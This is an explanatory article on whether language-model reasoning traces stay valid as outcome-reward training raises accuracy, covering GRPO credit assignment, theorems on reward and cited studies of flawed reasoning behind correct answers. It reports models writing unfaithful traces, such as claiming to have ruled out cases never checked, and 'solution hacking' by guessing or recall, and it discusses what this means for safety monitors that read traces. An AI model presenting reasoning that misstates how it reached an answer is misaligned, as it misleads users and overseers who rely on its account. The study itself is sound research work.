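# When AI answers improve but the reasoning gets worse: checking the validity of chains of thought

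## What makes a chain of thought valid

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace or just a trace, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. A trace is valid when its steps follow from the question and earlier steps, and together establish the answer. A model can reach a correct answer through wrong steps. Because developers mostly train and test models on the answer alone, accuracy can rise while the written reasoning gets worse.

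The term "chain of thought" goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers put a few worked solutions into a model's prompt and found that the model then wrote out its own steps. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Wei and colleagues called such text an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but left open what computation produces an answer.

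Writing out steps helps a language model because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token. It can therefore use an intermediate result later. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, also argue from complexity theory that a single pass through the network allows only a fixed depth of computation, whereas a chain of thought can grow with the difficulty of the problem. But a chain of thought can help the model without being a sound argument. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes reasoning as linking steps that logically follow from each other. He describes chains of thought more cautiously, as streams of synthetic text that come before an answer.

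### How a reasoning model learns to write a trace

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long trace before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek made one. The company's template instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, so a program can extract the answer and skip the rest.

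An outcome reward is a training reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. When an automatic check determines correctness, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In DeepSeek's first version, the model wrote 16 responses to each question. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise; for programming contests, it ran the code against test cases. Training then made whole responses, including the steps, more likely if they scored above the average for that question and less likely otherwise. The model also received a reward for putting the markers in place, but neither reward depended on whether the steps were correct.

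Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the traces of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher generates several responses to each question, developers usually discard those with wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the remaining responses token by token. Guo and colleagues assembled about 800,000 samples this way, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and trained open Qwen and Llama models on them with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Filtering on final answers keeps responses that reached the right answer by a wrong step, so the student learns the wrong step too. The student may also pick up the teacher's way of explaining without the knowledge behind it, a risk that *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines in medicine.

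Evaluators score only answers mostly because it is cheaper than marking the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses school mathematics problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can mark them by matching characters. Marking the traces meant recruiting people to read them step by step. In medicine, those people have to be experts, who are scarce. Benchmarks save money in the same way, and Nwadike and colleagues observe that companies announce progress in "reasoning" as a percentage of correct answers.

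Guo and colleagues considered using a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace. They decided against it because steps are hard to define and hard to label as right or wrong at scale, and because the model in training can easily exploit the scorer. They also left proofs out of the mathematics problems, since a proof's correctness is difficult to determine. Another DeepSeek team, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), later pointed out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model rewarded only for its answers can be right through flawed logic or "fortunate errors", and that theorem proving may have no final number to check.

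### Right and wrong answers, valid and invalid traces

The cafeteria question is enough to show how answers and traces come apart.

| Final answer | Trace | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 9 |
| Right | Invalid | 23 − 20 = 4. 4 + 6 = 9. Answer: 9 |
| Wrong | Invalid | 23 − 20 = 4. 4 + 6 = 10. Answer: 10 |
| Wrong | Valid | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 6 |

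A step error is a single step that is false or does not follow, regardless of whether the final answer is correct. The response that gets 4 apples and then answers 9 contains two step errors. Its subtraction gives one apple too many and its addition gives one too few, so the final answer is correct. A response with a correct final answer and an invalid trace is a false positive. The response that answers 10 makes the same subtraction error but then adds correctly. An outcome reward gives full marks to the first response and none to the second, even though the first contains more errors.

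A valid trace establishes the correct answer, so a wrong answer after one is rarer and must come from a fault outside the argument. Here the model miscopied its own result. In other cases the answer key is wrong, or the checking program fails to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form.

Cancelling errors are one of several causes of false positives. The grading instructions in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) also list numerical coincidence, where an illogical method happens to give the right number, and the "miracle step", where a correct equation appears without explanation after a series of wrong ideas. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes jumps in reasoning, where the trace leaves out steps that the conclusion needs and so doesn't establish the answer, even if every sentence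 in it is true.

### Properties that are easy to confuse

A step is a valid inference if it follows from the question and the steps before it, and factually correct if what it states is true. In a small arithmetic problem, validity and correctness are nearly the same, since valid inference from the given numbers produces only true statements. They can differ when a trace builds on an earlier mistake, as in 4 + 6 = 10 above. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) puts errors carried forward from earlier steps in a separate category, "accumulation error". Validity and correctness can also differ when a trace uses outside knowledge, as medical traces routinely do, because any step can introduce a false fact even when the reasoning around it is valid.

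A trace is sufficient if a reader can recover the answer from it alone. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by deleting the answer from the trace, giving the rest to a second model, and checking whether that model's answer changes when it also gets the question. The paper describes the measure as permissive because a trace can pass with necessary steps missing. A low score is more informative than a high one, since it means the trace hardly points to any answer.

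Causal importance is how much the model's own answer changes when someone cuts or alters its trace. Yu and colleagues cut the trace at successive points, make the model answer immediately, and compare each answer with the one it gives after the full trace. If the model is as likely to give its final answer before the first step as after the last, the steps made no difference to the answer.

A trace is faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Readers can't see that computation in the text, so tests of faithfulness are indirect. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. If the answer doesn't change that way, the trace is weak evidence of what the model did. If it does, faithfulness becomes more plausible, though the trace may still leave out something else that influenced the answer. Lee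 and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that "faithfulness" most commonly means that the text agrees with the question and with its own earlier steps, which is close to validity.

| What holds | What fails | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | Factual correctness | "Einstein was born in 1889 and lived 76 years, so he died in 1965." The sum is right and the birth year is wrong. |
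| Factual correctness | Valid inference | "Einstein was a physicist, so he died in 1955." Both halves are true and unconnected. |
| Sufficiency | Validity | "Four apples were left and five more arrived." A reader gets 9 from two wrong numbers. |
| Sufficiency | Causal importance | The model has settled on 9 before it writes a complete calculation. |
| Causal importance | Sufficiency | The answer depends on the trace, but the trace is too vague for anyone else to follow. |
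| Validity | Faithfulness | The model retrieves 9 from a memorised copy of the problem and writes a correct calculation that it did not use. |
| Faithfulness | Validity | The model computes 23 − 20 as 4, and the trace records the 4. |
| Causal importance | Faithfulness | A hint in the prompt shapes the trace, the trace settles the answer, and the trace never mentions the hint. |

A step can also be false and have no effect on the answer. In a multiple-choice medical question, a model may misstate the physiology behind an option it would have rejected anyway. The error doesn't change the answer, but a student who reads the explanation learns something untrue.

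### How many errors make a trace invalid

Long traces complicate the definition because a reasoning model may try an approach, notice a mistake and go back, leaving false statements in the trace that it later withdraws. *InT* (2026) therefore calls an error critical only if it is factual or logical, disrupts the line of reasoning, and goes uncorrected in later steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts the errors in traces with correct answers more finely. It distinguishes errors that are in exploratory branches or get repaired, errors in side claims, calculation slips that do not affect the conclusion, and real failures of the argument. If the question were only whether the cafeteria has more than five apples, the calculation slip in a trace that arrived at 10 would not affect the conclusion.

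Other researchers are stricter. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) use synthetic problems for which a program has the correct value of every quantity, and they accept a trace only if every part of it passes the program's checks. Jiang and colleagues flag a step in medical reasoning as an error if any claim in it is false. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution.

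How a study defines a valid trace can greatly change the rate of invalid traces it reports, so rates from different studies are comparable only if the definitions match. Comparisons of one model before and after training are more reliable when they use the same questions and the same marking rule, because a rule that is too strict will be equally strict both times. This holds only if training hasn't changed the style of the traces in a way that affects the marking.

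### The share of correct answers with a valid trace

To see whether reasoning keeps pace with accuracy, the number to follow is the share of correct answers whose trace is valid:

share = correct answers with a valid trace ÷ all correct answers

Puduppully and colleagues plot this share directly. Uesato and colleagues report its complement, the "trace error rate", which is the proportion of correctly answered problems whose trace has at least one wrong step. Both measures exclude wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues explain that bad traces are much harder to find when they end in a right answer, since anyone with an answer key can discard the others.

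Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before training, 540 of them with a valid trace. After training, it answers 800 correctly, 600 of them with a valid trace. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace has fallen from 90% to 75%. The model produces more sound solutions than before, so its reasoning has not simply decayed. But false positives, meaning correct answers with invalid traces, have risen from 60 to 200. Someone who trusts the reasoning behind every correct answer is now wrong 25% of the time, up from 10%.

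A change in the mix of correctly answered questions can cause part of such a fall. If the 200 newly correct answers are on harder problems, where traces are more often faulty, the share of valid traces drops even though the traces on the old problems are no worse. Comparing only the questions that the model answers correctly both times removes much of this effect. Any remaining fall is better evidence that training has changed the reasoning itself.

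Validity matters to people who read the trace, such as a pupil who wants to learn the method or a doctor who wants to know which findings support a diagnosis and which alternatives the model excluded. Jiang and colleagues point out that a false step can harm these readers whether or not the trace is faithful, because they act on the text. Validity also matters to developers who reuse traces as training data for the next model, and to those who build agents (systems that take actions with software tools), where one wrong intermediate step can spoil later work even if the immediate answer was right. It matters little to someone who needs only the answer and can check it.

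People who monitor models for safety read traces for signs of cheating or other unwanted behaviour. Above all, they need traces to be faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. A high share of valid traces does not guarantee this, since a model can write a flawless argument that had nothing to do with its answer. A falling share still matters to them. Puduppully and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for interpreting a trace literally, because text that is not a correct derivation for the given problem is a poor guide to how the model solved it. They also state that an invalid trace does not prove the absence of useful reasoning inside the model.

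## Why rewarding correct answers can reward invalid reasoning

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn more of it by writing valid traces more often or by reaching the right answer more often from invalid ones. Let v be the share of responses with a valid trace, a the chance of a right answer given a valid trace, and b the chance of a right answer given an invalid one. Then:

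accuracy = va + (1 − v)b

valid share of correct answers = va ÷ accuracy

Suppose that before training, half of a model's traces are valid (v = 0.5), and its answers are right 95% of the time with a valid trace (a = 0.95) and 10% of the time with an invalid one (b = 0.10). Out of 1,000 responses, 475 are right with a valid trace and 50 are false positives, meaning right with an invalid trace. Training then lowers v to 0.4 and raises b to 0.60, so 380 responses are right with a valid trace and 360 are false positives. Accuracy rises from 52.5% to 74%, although the model writes fewer valid traces.

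| | v | a | b | Accuracy | Valid share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 90% |
| After training, b rises | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 74% | 51% |
| After training, only v rises | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 74% | 97% |

The two trained models get the same score from a program that checks answers, but one used invalid reasoning to reach almost half of its correct answers, while the other did so for about 3%.

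### What raises b

Guessing alone can make b substantial. A blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time, and simple answers to open questions can also be guessed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained only on problems with integer answers. They found that before this training, the model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning.

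A model may also recall the answer because the problem was in its training data. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* treats many unexplained jumps to a correct equation as recall of this kind. Recall can be hard to tell from luck. In a 2024 competition problem that Wen and colleagues reproduce, the model had to find a bound on the diagonal of a rhombus centred on the origin. It assumed that the rhombus was a square, put the centre in the wrong place, and arrived at the correct answer, 480. The errors may have cancelled by chance, or the model may have recalled the answer and produced steps that led to it.

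In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model misread two facing south poles as attracting each other but still picked the right option in a question about two pairs of magnets. A single accident like this has little effect, but if the same misreading coincided with the right option across many training questions, it would become a learned shortcut that reliably earned reward.

Finally, a model can compute the answer inside the network and write down steps that played no part in computing it. As the model gets better at this, b rises, but the trace need not improve. This works best on problems that need few sequential steps, because one pass through the network has a fixed depth.

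### How GRPO gives every token the same credit

Developers often train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1. After the model has written a group of responses to a question and each has its reward r of 1 or 0, the training code takes two steps:

1. It subtracts the group's mean reward from r and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
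2. It applies that advantage to every token in the response. As *DRACO* (2026) explains, a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone.

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. The only reward, r, comes at the end, so the reward still to come is r at every position. GRPO subtracts the same group mean at each position, so the advantage is the same too. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how promising a partial response is, but GRPO leaves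 this network out to save memory and computation. *SAEPO* (2026) describes the same uniform credit across tokens in GSPO, a later variant of GRPO.

In the cafeteria problem, the response "23 − 20 = 4. 4 + 6 = 9" therefore gets the same advantage as the valid solution, and both false equations become more likely. The response "23 − 20 = 4. 4 + 6 = 10" gets a negative advantage, which also makes its correct addition less likely.

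Training on many responses corrects some of this, because a mistake that usually leads to wrong answers appears mostly in responses with negative advantages and so becomes rarer. This does not correct mistakes that leave the chance of a right answer unchanged or raise it. Assigning credit to individual steps would not solve the problem by itself, because the reward for each step would still depend on its effect on the answer. The full GRPO objective also limits the size of each update and may penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, but neither term depends on whether the steps are valid.

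### A theorem that GRPO favours correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues nevertheless prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO gives valid traces a positive advantage on average and invalid ones a negative advantage. They write α, β and p_c for the quantities called a, b and v here. For a given question, they assume that:

- the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one;
- a is greater than b, an assumption they call "logical coherence" and justify by the knowledge and logic that a model acquires in pre-training;
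- the group contains both right and wrong answers, so its standard deviation σ is above zero;
- the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

They also use a simplified update without the limit on its size or the penalty for drift.

The proof is short. A valid trace earns a reward of a on average, an invalid trace earns b, and the group mean is va + (1 − v)b. Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ gives:

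average advantage of a valid trace = (1 − v)(a − b) ÷ σ

average advantage of an invalid trace = −v(a − b) ÷ σ

When a exceeds b, the average is positive for valid traces and negative for invalid ones, so Wen and colleagues conclude that v increases with every update. The worked example's starting numbers give averages of +0.85 and −0.85. With b at 0.60 and v at 0.4, the averages are +0.48 and −0.32, so the update still favours valid traces, but less strongly.

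These are averages over all invalid traces. A false positive gets +0.95 at the start of the example, the same as a valid trace with a right answer. The average for invalid traces is negative only because 90% of them end in a wrong answer.

### What happens when b rises during training

The theorem takes a and b as given at each update. It can be applied again after b has changed, as long as a is still larger, but it describes only v, not b or the valid share of correct answers. Wen and colleagues expect b to fall as training removes spurious correlations, but they do not prove this.

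GRPO's own updates push b the other way. GRPO gives invalid traces a positive advantage when their answers are right and a negative one when their answers are wrong, so training raises the proportion of invalid traces that end in a right answer.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy when training includes a penalty for drift. In this idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two responses with right answers therefore keep their relative odds, whatever their reasoning. If every right response from the starting model in the worked example becomes ten times as likely before rescaling, accuracy rises from 52.5% to 92% and v from 0.50 to 0.83, as the theorem predicts. But b also rises, from 0.10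 to 0.53, and the valid share of correct answers stays at 90%.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in practice in *FAPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and had an AI judge check the reasoning behind its correct answers. The share of correct answers that the judge marked as having flawed reasoning stayed near 30% while accuracy rose.

Without the penalty for drift, the valid share can fall. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model the responses to a question as a few recurring ways of solving it, called "modes". Among modes that earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over. Suppose that five valid methods each make up 10% of responses, an invalid shortcut that gives the right answer makes up 40%, and the remaining 10% use invalid reasoning and give a wrong answer. Then a is 1 and b is 0.8,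 so the assumption that a exceeds b holds. But the shortcut is the most common mode that gives the right answer, so in this model it takes over and v falls towards zero. A positive average advantage is therefore not enough to make v rise. Wen and colleagues' conclusion also needs an assumption about how updates turn advantages into probabilities, which the version with the penalty satisfies.

Rad and colleagues also have a more hopeful result, about checkers that make random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a checker makes an error when it accepts a right answer reached through flawed steps. By that standard, let a be the rate at which the checker accepts good responses and b the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Rad and colleagues show that bad responses die out whenever a is greater than b, and that a smaller gap only slows this down.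 The result assumes that every bad response has the same chance of being accepted, so it doesn't cover a shortcut that the checker accepts every time.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks checked by test suites that let some faulty programs through. The share of such programs stayed flat in two of three model families and drifted down in the third.

Late in training, the theorem stops applying once every response in a group is right, because all advantages are then zero and training no longer corrects the remaining invalid traces. In a later version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report that most training questions in their run approached this point after 400 steps, but the median share of valid traces was only about 0.7. Since nearly all responses to those questions were right, b must have been close to 1. They acknowledge that answer rewards alone may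 not remove invalid traces, that a may not exceed b where a model's biases happen to produce right answers, and that the theorem covers only the questions used in training.

### When outcome rewards do lead to valid steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that outcome rewards can teach a small transformer to reason step by step, but only with suitable training data. Their task gives the model the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point on one of them. The model must find the last point of that chain, and may write other points before answering. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the task for every chain length without writing intermediate steps.

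The reward depends only on which end of the chain the model reaches. A model can earn nearly full reward by following the chain link by link, or by wandering back and forth along it for a very long time. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer learns to follow the links if enough training examples start within a fixed distance of the end. The required training time grows with the square of the chain's length, and the learned method works from any starting point. If all examples start at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model hardly changes, even when training time grows exponentially with the chain's length.

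The difference comes from how much the reward reveals about the steps. An untrained model often jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. On a long chain, almost every response contains such a jump, so the reward is nearly random. From a point near the end of a chain, the model sometimes reaches the end without jumping, and the reward then favours forward steps.

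The symmetry of the task keeps the chance of a correct answer after a jump at one half throughout training, so no shortcut can become more reliable. The result is good evidence that outcome rewards work when b cannot rise, but it doesn't show what happens when b can. The proof also assumes a simplified form of attention, exact gradients, and a model that already slightly prefers to move forwards.

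Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same dependence on data when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems of that difficulty. Training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture from 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems was not enough for the model to learn the hard ones. On a simpler version with a single chain of dependencies, an AI annotator found that 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the expected step-by-step method.

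### Multiple-choice questions a model cannot solve

A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question with no idea how to solve it. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, call a question solvable for a model if its true accuracy on the question is above 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing among k options. They use a sample of responses to estimate the probability that a question is solvable, initially assuming that every accuracy is equally likely. With five options and 32 responses, guessing gives 6.4 right answers on average. By their formula, a question with 3 right answers has about an 8% chance of being solvable, and one with 12 has about a 99% chance.

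This probability closely tracked whether an AI judge found at least one valid trace among the 32 responses. So v is close to zero on an unsolvable question, and almost every right answer is a false positive. The theorem of Wen and colleagues doesn't help here because the group contains few or no valid traces to reinforce.

GRPO adds to this problem by giving a right response more credit when fewer others in its group are right. In a group of 32, a single right response gets an advantage of +5.57, while each right response gets +1.00 if 16 are right and +0.18 if 31 are. The total advantage across a group's right responses is greatest when half are right, but the largest individual advantage goes to a lone right response, which is the most likely to be a lucky guess. Schumann and Riezler also fine-tuned models on single correct responses from questions of varying difficulty. Accuracy improved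 most with questions of intermediate difficulty, and less with those that the model rarely got right.

Even so, ordinary training on answers did not make the reasoning worse in their main mathematics experiment. They trained a small Llama model on AQuA, a set of five-option mathematics questions, using a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from 47.0% to 63.7% on AQuA and from 66.0% to 71.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the harder MATH problems, this share barely changed, from 45.7% to 46.3%, while accuracy rose from 45.1% to 62.5%. As a result, correct answers with invalid reasoning grew from roughly a quarter of all MATH responses to a third.

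## How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning

Studies of correct answers found flawed reasoning behind about 1% to just over half of the answers they examined. Much of this spread comes from which questions each study used and what it counted as a flaw. The most consistent finding is that flawed reasoning is more common on harder questions.

### Early estimates

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They checked by hand one Minerva solution to each of 100 MATH questions, 20 at each of five difficulty levels, and counted a correct answer as a false positive if its reasoning was incorrect or incomplete. The false positive rate was under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, and they estimated 8% for MATH as a whole.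 This version of Minerva answered only 28% of MATH questions correctly in one attempt, so the percentages are probably based on a few dozen correct answers, with very few at the hardest level.

In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) covered far more solutions by training a scorer, ReasonEval, on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. ReasonEval estimates the probability that each step has no mistakes in calculation or logic, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. They sampled 100 solutions to each MATH problem from each of ten models, and counted a correct answer as a false positive if its solution scored below 0.25.

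The weakest model, with 7% accuracy, had a false positive rate of 41%. A model with 19% accuracy had a rate of 17%, but the three most accurate models, at 26% to 31%, did no better, with rates between 17% and 23%. Higher accuracy therefore went with sounder reasoning only up to a point. People checked two of the models and found rates of 29% and 28%, close to the scorer's 30% and 31%. This agreement is limited evidence that the scorer is accurate, because Xia and colleagues used the human figures when choosing the threshold of 0.25.

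### Whether drawing more responses helps

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses has the correct answer, is especially vulnerable to false positives because one lucky response is enough. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but reaches the right answer by accident in 1% of its responses. With 256 responses, the chance of at least one right answer is 92%.

Minerva got the right answer in at least one of 256 responses on 84.5% of MATH problems, a measure called pass@256. Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions to problems where only one response had the right answer, and estimated that 30% of these solutions were false positives, meaning that the answer was correct but the reasoning was flawed. They estimated that pass@256 would be above 68% without false positives.

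In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, a separate scoring model chose the best of up to 256 responses from Llama and Qwen models, and annotators read the chosen solution step by step. They marked a correct answer as a false positive if the solution had missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations or misunderstood concepts, but could overlook minor mistakes that didn't affect the answer. Accuracy generally rose with the number of responses even after false positives were removed, so drawing more responses yielded more valid solutions. However, the gap between accuracy with and without false positives persisted. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N responses is correct, was far above the accuracy of the chosen responses, but this advantage shrank when false positives were excluded.

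One problem in that study asked for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model assumed that the expression equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and the correct answer, 17. It then checked that this expression stays within the limits. This proves that the sum can be 17, but the model never proved that it can't be larger.

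*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* reports a wider gap for a small Qwen3 model trained with outcome rewards. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the 2024 AIME problems. The figure fell to 27% when an attempt counted only if an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also accepted its reasoning.

### Six types of false positive

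For the same paper, four doctoral students read the small model's solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. They started from a list of error types drafted by Gemini and added explanations where a case did not fit. Of the 403 correct answers they labeled from this model, 152 (38%) were false positives, meaning that the reasoning was flawed. Across this model and a second version that the researchers had rewarded for its reasoning, the rate was 14% on MATH and 53% on the harder OlympiadBench. The paper sorts 131 of the small model's false positives into six types.

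| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that a rule holds for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area | 18 |
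| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws differ in severity. A missing check that x is not zero can often be repaired in one line, whereas a solution that is correct by coincidence can contain no reasoning worth keeping. In one problem, the model had to undo six rounds of a process that reflects and shifts a point. It mistook the three moves within each round for separate rounds, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still correct because every two rounds return the point to where it started.

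To investigate miracle steps, the researchers made the model answer without a reasoning trace and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other false positives. This fits the recall explanation, but it is only a correlation, and easily guessed answers could produce a similar pattern.

### A challenge set of 32 questions

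The researchers also tested four stronger models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each stronger model wrote one solution per question, and human annotators judged the solutions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. In one geometry problem, all four models overlooked some of the possible orders of four points on a line. The annotators found o4-mini's solutions very terse, so missing steps may explain part of its higher rate.

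These fractions apply only to questions chosen because a weak model could reach their answers without a valid argument and never solved them properly. The same shortcuts are likely to work for other models, so a model that rarely produces false positives on ordinary competition problems could produce many here. The sample is also small, so GPT-5's result is compatible with a true rate on such questions of anywhere from about 6% to 31%. The test does show that much stronger models still produce false positives.

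### Illogical shortcuts on Putnam problems

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a narrower flaw in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They call the flaw an "unfaithful illogical shortcut", meaning an obviously invalid deduction that the written argument depends on but does not acknowledge. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered n = 1 only, but after trying one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, it wrote that careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

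The study used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. An AI judge answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, and one of the researchers reviewed every solution it flagged. The table gives the share of correct answers with a confirmed shortcut.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 13 of 69 (19%) | The same model with extended thinking: 5 of 114 (4%) |
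| DeepSeek | V3: 3 of 79 (4%) | R1: 2 of 172 (1%) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B: 10 of 51 (20%) | QwQ 32B Preview: 1 of 105 (1%) |

The true rates may be higher, since nobody reviewed the solutions that the judge passed. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all the shortcuts, because Claude also used shortcuts on the 2024 exam, which was held after its training data ended.

Arcuschin and colleagues then had Claude make two new attempts at each of the 13 problems where it had taken a confirmed shortcut. Of these 26 attempts, 17 contained a shortcut, but only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer. On problems like these, checking only the attempts with correct answers misses most of the shortcuts.

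The paper also suggests that the strongest models are aware of their errors, but the evidence is weak. When Claude judged its own work in a separate conversation, it found an illogical step in all 13 flawed solutions, but also in 40 of its 56 other correct solutions.

### Olympiad problems and the figures for 2026

Competition problems allow a direct comparison because graders can mark both the answer and the full solution. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work of this kind. On IneqMath, a benchmark of inequality problems, the accuracy of the best models drops substantially when every step must be correct. Experts grading contest proofs, including for work on the MathArena benchmark, found invalid proofs from models that score well on final answers. However, proof scores directly give the false positive rate only if the same problems also have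 answers that graders can mark separately.

Ren and colleagues study "solution hacking", where a model reaches the right answer by search, guessing or recall and skips the derivation the problem is meant to test. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and found hacking in 35%. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an AI auditor had already flagged, so this is not a general rate.

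A panel of AI judges, tuned on the expert labels, then examined 3,528 solutions from eleven models. Among correct answers, it flagged 8% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11% from Kimi K3, 21% from GPT-5.5, 24% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44% from the much older GPT-4.1. Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacked solutions that experts found. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. If both error rates held everywhere, the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%.

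Hacking was more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on textbook problems, 28% on competition problems and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. For only the strongest version from each model family, the rates were 16% on competition problems and 26% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Some hacked solutions are still valid. In one problem, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because the model searched numerically instead of using the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer is correct.

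They also tested whether models could have derived the answers they had reached by shortcuts. When the instructions discouraged shortcuts and let models give up, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were correct and reached without shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models gave up on 22.5% of the problems, which suggests that they could not derive many of the answers they had previously reached by shortcuts.

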